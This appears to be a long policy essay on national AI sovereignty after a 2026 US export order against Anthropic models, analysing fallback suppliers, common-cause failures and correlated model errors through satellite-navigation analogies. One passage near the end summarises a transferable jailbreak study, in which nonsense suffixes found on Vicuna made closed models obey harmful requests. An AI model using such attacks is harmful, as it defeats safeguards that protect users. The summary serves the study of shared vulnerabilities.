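For the time being he pointed to an executive order that Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" who get early access. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not cooperate. According to the British law firm TLT (2026), a new White House framework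 was giving the government early access to frontier models by August.

On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted the first users of Mythos 5, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices had asked it to limit the release, according to Information Matters' British newsletter *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for public release on 9 July.

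Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received a request rather than a licence requirement. The effect on foreign users was much the same, except that OpenAI delayed a new model while Anthropic withdrew one already in use. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) asks how voluntary the review process can be after what happened to Anthropic. A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order, because there is no legal document to strike down. If Washington can get what it wants through requests, it may rarely need to issue another order.

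### How allies reacted

Two days after the letter, the European Commission objected to the treatment of Europeans as outsiders, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off models a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European models.

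The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one. Britain had a stronger claim than most allies because its AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, held its summit that week at Évian-les-Bains in France. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed giving allies "trusted partner" status, which would have exempted them from the American block. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of depending on a single provider. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also attended and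 asked the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment. The trusted partners that Lutnick approved on 26 June were American organisations.

The cut-off was soon discussed in Britain's Parliament. In July the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the country risked having its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026). But the same week Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI, told another committee that the government preferred to secure chips, diversify suppliers and make Britain harder to do without, and was not trying to spend large sums on a frontier language model, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

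The *Financial Times* reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of a longer cut-off from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026), a summary by Lumenova AI, which sells AI governance software, describes two parts of the assessment. The first estimates what British firms lose if they go without a new frontier model for even a few weeks while foreign competitors use it. The second examines whether foreign users of the newest models could exploit weaknesses in British systems before anyone repairs them. The assessment was due within weeks, but the government does not appear to have published a result.

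The second line of work matters because a cut-off can leave Britain worse off than if nobody had the model. This happens if hackers abroad can use a model that finds software flaws and British defenders cannot.

University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises its researchers' warning to Washington that unexplained restrictions will push even allies into costly duplication, as the fear of losing GPS led Europe to build Galileo. The researchers do not think Britain should attempt this, though, because they consider competing head-to-head with the United States and China all but impossible.

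### Can Washington cut off its allies alone?

Allies can take some comfort from how clumsy the order was. It hit American customers as hard as foreign ones and kept Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model they were supposed to fix. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If the United States cannot cut off its allies without cutting off its own companies, it will probably cut them off rarely and briefly.

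But much of that protection came from the way Lutnick worded this order. It covered every foreign country and every foreigner living in the United States, so Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign locations alone, and it had no reliable way to check nationality. An order that applied only to users in named countries would be much easier to obey, because a company can block them by their internet addresses and billing details. Some people would get around the block, but a ministry or a bank could hardly run its services on such workarounds.

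The exemption of 26 June was more precise than the order issued two weeks earlier. Lutnick approved organisations, and each approval covered the organisation's foreign employees, so nobody had to check their nationality. The department could now let chosen American organisations use Mythos 5 while allied ones waited. Some allied organisations still lacked access after the controls ended. CMS, a law firm, cites a Reuters report that many major British banks still could not use Mythos.

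A list of approved organisations works best for a specialised model with few users, or for a new model that nobody relies on yet, such as GPT-5.6 in June. The government has not tried to withdraw a popular model from only some countries. Fable 5 went directly from being available to nobody to being available to everybody.

The case of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests that access can be restricted selectively and quietly. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) says officials suspected that the American government was involved. *Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR, goes further and states that the United States asked developers to hold back new models from the institute.

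## How a second supplier keeps a service running

A government that cannot rule out a cut-off can keep a fallback, a second system that takes over when the first is unavailable. Engineers call this redundancy, and hospitals keep diesel generators for the same reason. The argument for it in AI has five premises:

1. A public service depends on a model that is sometimes unavailable.
2. The interruptions do enough harm to justify paying for a fallback.
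3. Another model can do the same work well enough.
4. The service can switch quickly, and the fallback has enough computing power for the extra load.
5. The two models rarely fail at the same time.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that each supplier is unavailable for a fraction *q* of the time, and that their failures are independent, so that trouble at one makes trouble at the other no more likely. The fraction of the time when both are down is then:

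$$q \times q = q^2$$

If *q* is 0.5 per cent, one supplier is down for about 44 hours a year. Two are down together 0.0025 per cent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. A third supplier would reduce that to about four seconds, but few services need so little downtime.

The 13-minute figure holds only if the two suppliers fail independently. If a single event can disable both, the real figure could be much closer to 44 hours.

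An average also does not show how long each interruption lasts. Losing a model for 19 days once in ten years, as happened to Fable 5's users in June 2026, averages about 46 hours a year, almost the same as ordinary outages 0.5 per cent of the time. Most offices can wait out an hour but not 19 days, so a fallback against a cut-off has to do the work properly for weeks.

### How often AI services fail

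AI companies publish availability figures, usually for the past 90 days. A ministry should look mainly at those for the API, the connection a customer's software uses to send questions to a model. The figures in the table come from the status pages of OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic (2026), the Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centre reliability, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

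| Period | API | Availability | Hours lost per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to March 2026 | OpenAI | 99.99% | 0.2 |
| 90 days to late April 2026 | Anthropic | about 99.05% | about 20 |
| 90 days to 10 June 2026 | Anthropic | 99.17% | 18 |
| 90 days to 26 August 2026 | Anthropic | 99.46% | 12 |
| 90 days to 4 September 2026 | OpenAI | 99.94% | 1.3 |

Half a per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for Anthropic's downtime but too high for OpenAI's. On the latest figures, if the two APIs failed independently, both would be down at the same time for less than two minutes a year.

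These figures make the providers look more reliable than they are. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute. Between February 2023 and August 2024 ChatGPT had 5,185 minutes of full or partial outage, which this method reduces to 2,744. Anthropic reported 99.46 per cent for the 90 days to 26 August 2026, even though they include the whole of the June cut-off. Its older models kept running, so the loss of the two newest for 19 days had little or no effect on the figure.

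User complaints suggest that outages have become more common. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of a report by the network-testing company Ookla, four large AI services had six days of high disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts as highly disrupted when a service draws more than ten times its median number of complaints, so growth in the number of users may explain part of the rise.

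Most causes of outages are ordinary engineering faults. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and day-to-day operations. A national model would need the same kinds of machines and software, and a small team running one for the first time would probably have more outages than OpenAI does.

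A second model also doesn't help when the fault is in a service that the model uses. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's incident log, Claude's tools for reading Microsoft 365 mail and calendars returned errors for more than 24 hours because of a fault at Microsoft. Another company's model would probably have had the same trouble.

### The week Galileo stopped

Satellite navigation faced a much harsher test in July 2019. Control centres on the ground calculate the orbits and clock errors of Galileo's satellites, and send the satellites fresh figures as often as several times an hour. That month engineers were upgrading the centres one after another, and the usual backup between them was not available.

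According to ESA's *Lessons Learned from the Galileo programme*, three independent things went wrong in quick succession on 10 July. Someone mishandled temporary equipment for an upgrade, a machine that helps set Galileo's reference time malfunctioned, and that machine was also in a non-standard configuration. Service would have continued if only one or two of these problems had occurred. By 0:50 UTC on 11 July, the system could no longer generate navigation data, and the interruption lasted six days.

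An inquiry board appointed by the European Commission also found deeper causes. The European Parliament (2021) lists them as Galileo's organisation and management, human factors, and a complex, non-standard system configuration.

Switching to the spare equipment did not end the July Galileo outage. Engineers had to go through the logs to understand the fault, and by then the estimates of orbits and clocks had drifted too far for a quick restart. In *The July Galileo Outage*, Hubert calls what followed a "cold boot" and points out that a live backup centre would have given the engineers a good place to restart from.

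The European GNSS Service Centre reports that users could get an adequate position from Galileo only 81 per cent of the time that July, compared with well over 99 per cent in August and September. The operator had promised only 77 per cent, so a six-day outage did not breach its target for positioning.

Most people probably noticed nothing when Galileo failed. AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* reports that receivers using several systems kept working with GPS and the others, while receivers that used only Galileo stopped working. According to DLR's *European Galileo satellite navigation system resumes Initial Services* (2019), 700 million devices could already use Galileo alongside other systems. These devices needed no instruction to switch, which helped because official notice was slow. A commentator quoted in Gutierrez's *Brussels View* complained that the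 first notice came 14 hours after the failure.

The switch caused users no trouble because Europe and the United States had agreed on a common signal design in 2004. Phones were already receiving signals from several systems at once, so losing Galileo left them with fewer satellites but put no extra load on GPS.

GPS has also failed. In January 2016, eleven months before Galileo began its services, a fault in ground software made GPS satellites broadcast wrong data, and some users had trouble for up to 12 hours.

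### What it takes to change AI models

Two AI models can answer the same question in plain English, but a ministry's software has to send the question in the format each company uses. The formats for tools, such as a benefits database search that the model can start itself, still need adapters, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026). A shared standard called the Model Context Protocol has reduced this work. But providers now also store a customer's past conversations and documents, which are harder to move to another provider.

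Some customers put a gateway between their systems and the models. This software accepts requests in one format and passes each one to whichever model is available. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) predicts that such gateways will make it cheaper to use several suppliers.

Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to do a job, usually still work fairly well when moved to another model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that giving models prompts tuned for other models reduced their accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.4 per cent on average. The effect varies a lot, though. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that, on chess puzzles, the prompt tuned for one model improved all seven of the others, while the prompt tuned for another made five of the other seven worse.

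The harm is probably greater for agents, which work through many steps without supervision. If each step became 1.4 per cent less likely to succeed, and any failed step made the whole task fail, an agent would complete a 50-step task about half as often.

Testing and approval take the most effort. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe replacing a model at their own company, Verint. The model was part of a system that answers contact-centre staff's questions from a set of source texts and handles 5.3 million chats a month across six world regions. The system used a small model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was about to be retired. Verint's products lose a model this way about once a year.

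Before any testing, Verint rejected many candidates because of bias, licensing, cost, or rules about where data must stay, which left eleven. Two open-weight models from OpenAI dropped out because they could not reliably produce the format the rest of the software needed. Another model had the same problem until engineers added examples to its prompt. The team then compared the remaining models with the old one on about 250 questions, and graded a sample by hand to learn how far it could trust the automatic scoring. Three more models failed on accuracy and one was too slow.

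Verint chose Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and an Amazon model for requests that include files. A newer Anthropic model gave more accurate answers, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four non-US regions the team compared. The engineers also tried three ways of adapting the old prompt to the Amazon model, but none clearly beat the original.

Verint could plan the vetting and testing, but a ministry that lost its model overnight would have to do the same work in an emergency or skip it.

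Few organisations replace a supplier if they can avoid it. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed provider in the past year, while 66 per cent upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Firms tend to add suppliers instead, and each new one brings another security review, billing system and set of controls to learn. An added supplier provides a fallback only if it can do the first one's job. A company that uses one model for programming and another for customer letters has no fallback for either task.

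*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) treats usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, as a sign that switching costs discourage customers from moving. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text there in mid-2025, although open models cost far less and reached some 90 per cent of their performance. But OpenRouter makes switching easy, so its users may have thought the extra performance worth the money.

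Computing power is the hardest part of a fallback to arrange at short notice. When a large provider goes down, its customers all turn to the same few alternatives. Anthropic received 40 per cent of enterprise spending on language models in 2025, according to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*. If spending is a rough guide to use, the other suppliers would have to handle two-thirds more work to replace it. They are unlikely to have that many idle chips, and would probably serve their existing customers first. A ministry therefore needs either a fallback contract that reserves capacity or its own chips.

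### A fallback in use and a fallback in reserve

A phone's second navigation system is always running, whereas Galileo's backup control centre was not ready when engineers needed it. Hubert remarks that rarely used backups often cannot take over at once. If the fallback fails to start one time in ten, a service whose main model is down for 44 hours a year is unavailable for about 4.6 hours instead of 13 minutes. Slow switching has a similar effect, because 30 outages a year with a ten-minute changeover each add up to five hours.

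A ministry can avoid much of this by sending some of its everyday work, say a tenth, to the second model. Staff then notice when an update breaks a prompt, and the security approval stays current. But the ministry has to maintain and test two versions of everything, and it still needs a guarantee that the second model can take on all of the work if the first fails.

Using the same open-weight model from two hosting companies is cheaper than using two different models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists the testing customers have already done on a model as one reason they keep using it, and a customer who changes only the host can reuse much of that testing. A second host protects against a failure at the first but not against a flaw in the model.

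### The second supplier can be foreign

A second supplier gives the same protection regardless of who owns the suppliers. When Galileo failed in July 2019, a phone in Brazil could still use GPS, although Brazil owned neither system. A ministry that signs contracts with two foreign AI companies gets the same kind of protection without training its own model. A foreign open-weight model running on domestic computers would also provide it.

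Redundancy alone is a weak reason to build a national model. As a fallback, a national model is worth its cost only if it would probably keep working when the foreign ones fail together. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had outages within hours of one another, while Google's Gemini stayed up. Notebookcheck found no explanation from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two American suppliers are also subject to the same government, so its decisions could affect both.

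### What a weaker fallback is worth

Many fallbacks will be worse than the main model. Suppose one does 90 per cent of the work to an acceptable standard. Over 44 hours of outages, the other 10 per cent is equivalent to losing the service completely for 4.4 hours, about 20 times the 13 minutes when both models are down. The quality of the fallback therefore matters far more than the small chance that both models fail at once.

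Translation suffers least when a service switches to a fallback model. Casey and colleagues cite research that found that Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, translates more than 33 languages well. A clumsy sentence does little harm in most documents, and a human translator can correct the important documents. Languages with little text online are probably an exception, and a national model trained on them could be a better fallback.

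In public services, a weaker backup model is useful if staff can handle the cases it can't. Casey and colleagues preferred a model that answered "I don't know" to one that gave a confident wrong answer. A cautious backup in a benefits office could likewise pass more cases to staff, but only if the office has not cut those staff because the main model was doing their work. The two models may also reach different decisions on the same claim, so a person's benefits could depend on which one was running that day.

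Cyber defence is the hardest case because a fallback's usefulness depends on which model the attacker has. A fallback that finds 90 per cent of the flaws in a hospital's software leaves the rest to anyone with a better model, and an intruder may need only one. The gap does not always matter, since weaker models matched Fable 5 on the code behind the June order. A few hours on a weaker model would rarely matter either, because repairs often take days. But over several weeks, attackers with the better model could work through one system after another. A second frontier supplier is therefore much more useful here than a weaker domestic model, but Washington could restrict that supplier too, as it did Anthropic in June.

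## When the backup fails with the main system

If two suppliers are each down 0.5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But their failures are often not independent. On 18 November 2025 many people could not open ChatGPT or Claude, although OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with separate models and staff. Both companies used Cloudflare, a firm that carries and filters web traffic, and an oversized configuration file had crashed Cloudflare's software around the world. This was a common-cause failure, in which a single event disables both the main system and its fallback.

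### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers studied this problem early because a reactor's safety depends on spare pumps and valves. A second pump doesn't help if the same flood disables both or the same technician miscalibrates both. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline for modelling such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest way to calculate the effect is the beta-factor model, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes. A share β (beta) of each system's failures comes from causes that hit both systems at once, and the rest are independent. If each supplier is down for a fraction *q* of the time, both are down for:

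$$P = \beta q + \left((1-\beta)\,q\right)^2$$

The first term covers shared failures and the second covers coincidences. With *q* at 0.5 per cent and β at 10 per cent, shared failures cause 4.4 hours of joint downtime a year and coincidences add 11 minutes. The total is therefore about 4.6 hours, compared with 13 minutes if the two systems failed independently.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both suppliers down, per year |
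|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

A third supplier exposed to the same causes would remove nearly all of the 11 minutes and none of the 4.4 hours.

A fallback's independence can therefore matter more than its reliability. Suppose a domestic fallback is down 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often as a large provider, but never for the same reason as the main model. The two would be down together for about 2.2 hours a year, less than half as long as two large providers with a beta of 10 per cent. The large provider would be the better fallback only if the domestic model were down for more than 38 days a year.

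Nobody appears to have published a beta for AI suppliers, meaning the share of one system's failures that also take down its backup. For industrial equipment, the safety standard IEC 61508 gives engineers a checklist of factors such as physical separation and differences in design, and the score translates into a beta of between 0.5 and 10 per cent. Two AI suppliers could easily have a higher beta, and it would depend on the cause of the failure. Two American providers may have few engineering faults in common, but an export rule covering every American frontier model would stop both. A ministry therefore learns more by asking how each type of event would affect its two suppliers than from a single average.

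### Planning for the loss of a whole constellation

All the satellites in a navigation system depend on the same ground control, so a mistake there can corrupt many signals at once. In 2002, a faulty correction for the ionosphere, the charged layer of the atmosphere that delays radio signals, caused errors of up to 16 metres on multiple GPS satellites for several days (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Jackknife ARAIM*). RAIM, the traditional safety check in aircraft receivers, was poorly suited to such a fault because it compares signals from one system's satellites and typically assumes that no more than one is wrong.

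Its successor, advanced RAIM (ARAIM), uses several constellations and allows for the failure of an entire one, so it needs a probability for that failure. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring Performance Analysis Report* (2025), from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the current values. At any given moment, the probability that a common cause has made two or more satellites send misleading signals without a timely warning is 10⁻⁸ for GPS and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for Galileo. On average, that is about 0.3 seconds a year for GPS and 1.8 hours a year for Galileo.

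The figures for constellation-wide faults in GPS and Galileo both rest on the operators' own commitments, and experience can't confirm the GPS figure. The FAA lists seven GPS faults between January 2008 and June 2023, each on a single satellite. But one constellation-wide fault lasting an hour would use up GPS's allowance for more than 11,000 years, so 15 years without one is weak evidence that GPS meets it. Galileo's figure is much higher partly because the system is newer. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, fault rates may be higher for new constellations and fall as they mature. A country's first national AI model would probably follow the same pattern.

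The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup (2019), which designed a reference version of the method, describes how an aircraft's receiver uses these probabilities during a landing approach:

1. It treats the failure of each satellite and of each constellation as independent events, and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of each combination.
2. It works through the combinations, starting with single failures, until the ones it has not covered add up to less than 8 × 10⁻⁸. The total risk budget for an approach is 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million.
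3. For each combination it covers, it calculates the aircraft's position again without the suspect satellites and compares the result with the position from all of them. A large difference triggers an alert.
4. It calculates how far off the position could be without the receiver noticing, to within the risk budget. For the most demanding approaches, that limit must stay below 35 metres vertically.

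With the published values, a receiver must keep a position that uses no Galileo satellites in case Galileo fails. It can ignore a constellation-wide GPS fault, whose probability is below the threshold. If the two systems are independent, the probability that both fail at once is 2 × 10⁻¹², or 50,000 times smaller than the budget. Even if every constellation-wide GPS fault also struck Galileo, the probability would be 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the budget. Aviation can tolerate some doubt about independence because one of its systems has an extremely low failure rate, which no AI supplier comes close to matching.

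The second system also brings its own problems. In simulations by Yan and colleagues using the usual ARAIM method, adding Galileo to GPS raised the vertical limit from about 50 metres to over 60 metres. Galileo's errors include more extreme values than the method assumes. A better statistical model brought the limit for the two systems together below 40 metres. A ministry that adds a second AI model without studying how it fails could also end up with weaker guarantees than before.

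### Faults that another system can expose

On 2 April 2014 every GLONASS satellite began broadcasting wrong orbit data, and Russia took about 11 hours to correct it. A receiver that relied on GLONASS alone was useless for most of that time. One that also tracked GPS could detect the mismatch, if its makers had programmed it to check.

The GPS fault of January 2016 was harder to see. After the US Air Force retired an old satellite, its ground software sent out a wrong value for the difference between GPS time and the world's civil time. The error was about 13 millionths of a second. Positions stayed correct because receivers don't need that value to work out a position, which is probably why the FAA's list of GPS faults leaves the event out. But alarms went off for hours in telecoms networks that take their time from GPS. A receiver that also read the time from GLONASS could have caught the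 mistake.

Both were faults in one operator's ground system, as was a Galileo clock failure in December 2020 (Elango, Al-Tahmeesschi and colleagues, 2022, *Protecting GNSS Against Intentional Interference*). The other satellite navigation systems kept working because different organisations developed and operate them (Joubert, Reid and Noble, 2020, *Developments in Modern GNSS and Its Impact on Autonomous Vehicle Architectures*). This independence is the strongest argument satellite navigation offers for a national AI model.

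If two systems disagree, a user knows that at least one is wrong but not which one. A third system allows a majority vote, but the vote will be wrong if two of the systems make the same mistake.

### Shared frequencies

The same navigation systems are far less independent when someone attacks their signals. Four different powers run GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou, but all four systems broadcast civilian signals around 1575 megahertz and use or plan to use a second band around 1176 megahertz. The signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a cheap jammer on the same band blocks them all. Elango and colleagues note that some people use jammers to stop their employers from tracking them. A truck driver who does this can block all four systems for everyone nearby.

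The overlap between GPS and Galileo is partly deliberate. Their common signal design of 2004 made it easy to switch between them, but also made them easier to jam together. A receiver that uses both bands gets some protection, since a simple jammer may cover only one.

AI services face a similar trade-off. A gateway lets users switch quickly to a fallback model, but a fault in the gateway cuts off every model behind it. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol can also give an attacker one way into all of them.

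### What a national model shares with a foreign one

Most developers outside China train and run their models on Nvidia chips with Nvidia's software. A serious security flaw in that software would affect a national model and a foreign one at the same time, and operators might have to shut down both to install the fix.

**Cloud and network.** A national model hosted in an Amazon or Microsoft data centre is exposed to the same faults as the company's other customers, and to American law. As the Cloudflare failure showed, the shared dependency can be a firm few users have heard of. A domestic data centre with its own connections to government offices avoids these problems, and would keep working if someone cut the undersea cables that carry traffic to foreign providers.

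Developers train on much of the same public web, so a false claim that appears on thousands of pages, or text that an attacker plants there, can end up in models built in different countries.

**Base weights.** Many national models start from a foreign one. According to *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, the Saudi state-backed AI company HUMAIN built its Arabic models on Llama 2, which the American company Meta published in 2023. Meta can't switch those models off, but they still have any weakness in Llama 2 that HUMAIN's further training did not remove, and anyone can download Llama 2 and search for such weaknesses.

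A developer that builds on foreign weights also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish them. The essay reports that Alibaba released the two latest models in its Qwen series without publishing their weights, and that Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed partly because it triggered internal safety thresholds. If companies continue to withhold weights, national models built on foreign weights would still run but gradually fall behind.

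Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, passes on some of that model's mistakes and habits. This link is the hardest for a buyer to detect, since the finished weights are the developer's own.

South Korea has found it difficult to define a home-made model. The government wanted its five national teams to train their models from scratch. Around New Year 2026, the head of a rival company accused one team, Upstage, of deriving its model from one made by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. Another team, Naver Cloud, used an image-processing component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen, and in January the science ministry dropped the company from the project. Naver maintained that the core of the model was its own.

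The borrowed image component mattered little for resilience, because it would have kept working if Alibaba had withdrawn support, and its flaws would have affected images rather than text. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a test of whether a team can do the work itself.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Shared mistakes do little harm when a backup model only takes over during an outage, because a model that makes the same errors as the main one can still replace it. They matter when one model checks another's work, when an attacker exploits the same weakness in both, or when a flaw is serious enough that the operator must withdraw the main model.

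Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
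|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, having different owners made them only slightly less likely to give the same answer. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, still gave the same answer to about 40 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. More accurate models agreed more often. One model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller American company, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

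Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tackled a problem with such comparisons. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions simply because both are usually right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

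A similarity score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and 1 means they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions rather than the models, because a well-written exam has tempting wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that by measuring how strongly each question's wrong answers attracted all the other models. Across 38 models and ten sets of tests, pairs still failed together more often than chance, but the excess was modest, about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. They found they could predict this excess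 by compressing the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions and measuring how much their text patterns overlapped. The fifth of pairs with the least overlap had about half as much excess agreement as the fifth with the most.

The correction is right for studying how models come to resemble each other. But a tax office gets the same wrong answer twice whether two models share a mistake because of their training or because the question was misleading, so the cause hardly matters to it.

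More recent tests on practical tasks found similar overlaps:

- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation between pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.
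- **Programming.** *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reviews experiments in which models write several versions of a program and the majority result counts. In one, voting among three versions cut failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models brought less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced.
- **Fact-checking.** *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tried an auditor from a different developer's model family, and it shared as many errors with the judge as before. What helped was pairing a model that hesitated to commit itself with a more decisive one.

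A second model can therefore be a useful check, but its developer's name or nationality is a poor guide to how useful. A government can find out at little expense by giving both models a few hundred questions from its own work and counting the errors they share. A national model trained on local court records, or in a language with little presence on the web, might well make different errors from the American models. But it would probably also be weaker and so make more errors overall.

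### Attacks that work on several models

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues tested whether an attack designed on one model would work on another. They used Vicuna, a set of small open-weight models whose inner workings they could examine, to find strings of nonsense characters that made the models obey harmful requests. They then added the same strings to requests to closed models, which they could not examine. The attack succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5, 66 per cent to Google's PaLM 2 and 54 per cent to GPT-4, but only 2 per cent to Claude 2.

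The researchers suspected that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. If so, training on another model's outputs can pass on its weaknesses as well as its skills. These models are long out of date, and developers have since blocked this particular attack, but the spread from 2 to 88 per cent still shows that two models can share almost all of their exposure to an attack or almost none.

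The jailbreak behind the June 2026 order is a more recent case, since in Anthropic's tests other models could write the same exploit as Fable 5. If that ability had justified withdrawing Fable 5, it would have justified withdrawing the fallbacks too.

### Suppliers under one government

A legal order is the clearest common cause of failure, because companies in the same country have to obey it however different their engineering is. The June order named only Anthropic, but Washington also made a request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6, so it was briefly holding back the newest models of both companies. Washington could also send licence letters to several developers on the same day, or publish a general rule.

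A European ministry with contracts at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is therefore well protected if the US government falls out with one of those companies, but it has almost no protection in a dispute between the US and Europe. A supplier from a third country would help in that dispute, unless its government joined the American measures or its service ran on an American cloud.

### Which national models add independence

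The table compares three fallbacks for a ministry whose main model is an American one accessed remotely. It assumes that a domestic company runs the second and third on chips already in the country.

| Event | Second American supplier | Foreign open-weight model | National model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering fault at the main supplier | Works, unless both use the same cloud or network firm | Works | Works |
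| US order against one company | Works | Works | Works |
| US order against all remote access from the country | Fails | Works | Works |
| Loss of international internet links | Fails | Works | Works |
| Ban on chip exports to the country | Works | Works until the chips wear out | Works until the chips wear out |
| Foreign developers stop publishing weights | Works | Works but falls behind | Works |
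| Serious flaw in the open-weight model | Works, unless it shares the flaw | Fails | Works, unless it shares the flaw |
| Mistake learned from common web data | Often fails | Often fails | Often fails |

Most of the extra independence comes from running a model domestically, which a ministry can do with weights it has already downloaded. A national model adapted from foreign weights, like HUMAIN's, belongs in the same category as a foreign open-weight model, because local training may improve its answers but does little to make it a safer fallback.

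Training a model from scratch adds protection against a flaw in the downloaded model and against an end to the supply of new ones. Keeping several unrelated open-weight models would remove much of the first risk at lower cost. An end to supply is the better reason to build, because it would leave every country that relies on published weights with ageing models at the same time, and developing the skills to train a replacement takes years.

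A government gets these benefits only if it also controls the rest of the system. A national model trained from scratch but hosted by an American cloud company would be cut off by the same order as the model it was meant to replace.

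## How dependence becomes leverage

A state that could lose its AI supply may give way on other matters to keep it, even if nobody cuts it off. Britain faced this kind of pressure over its currency in 1956, when it invaded Egypt with France and Israel after Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. Speculators were selling the pound, and the United States, Britain's closest ally, threatened to withhold support for the currency. Britain withdrew its troops. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) uses the episode to illustrate how governments turn economic strength into influence abroad. It traces the theory to a 1945 book by the economist Albert Hirschman, who had watched Nazi Germany use trade to put pressure on its neighbours.

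### What a supplier can demand

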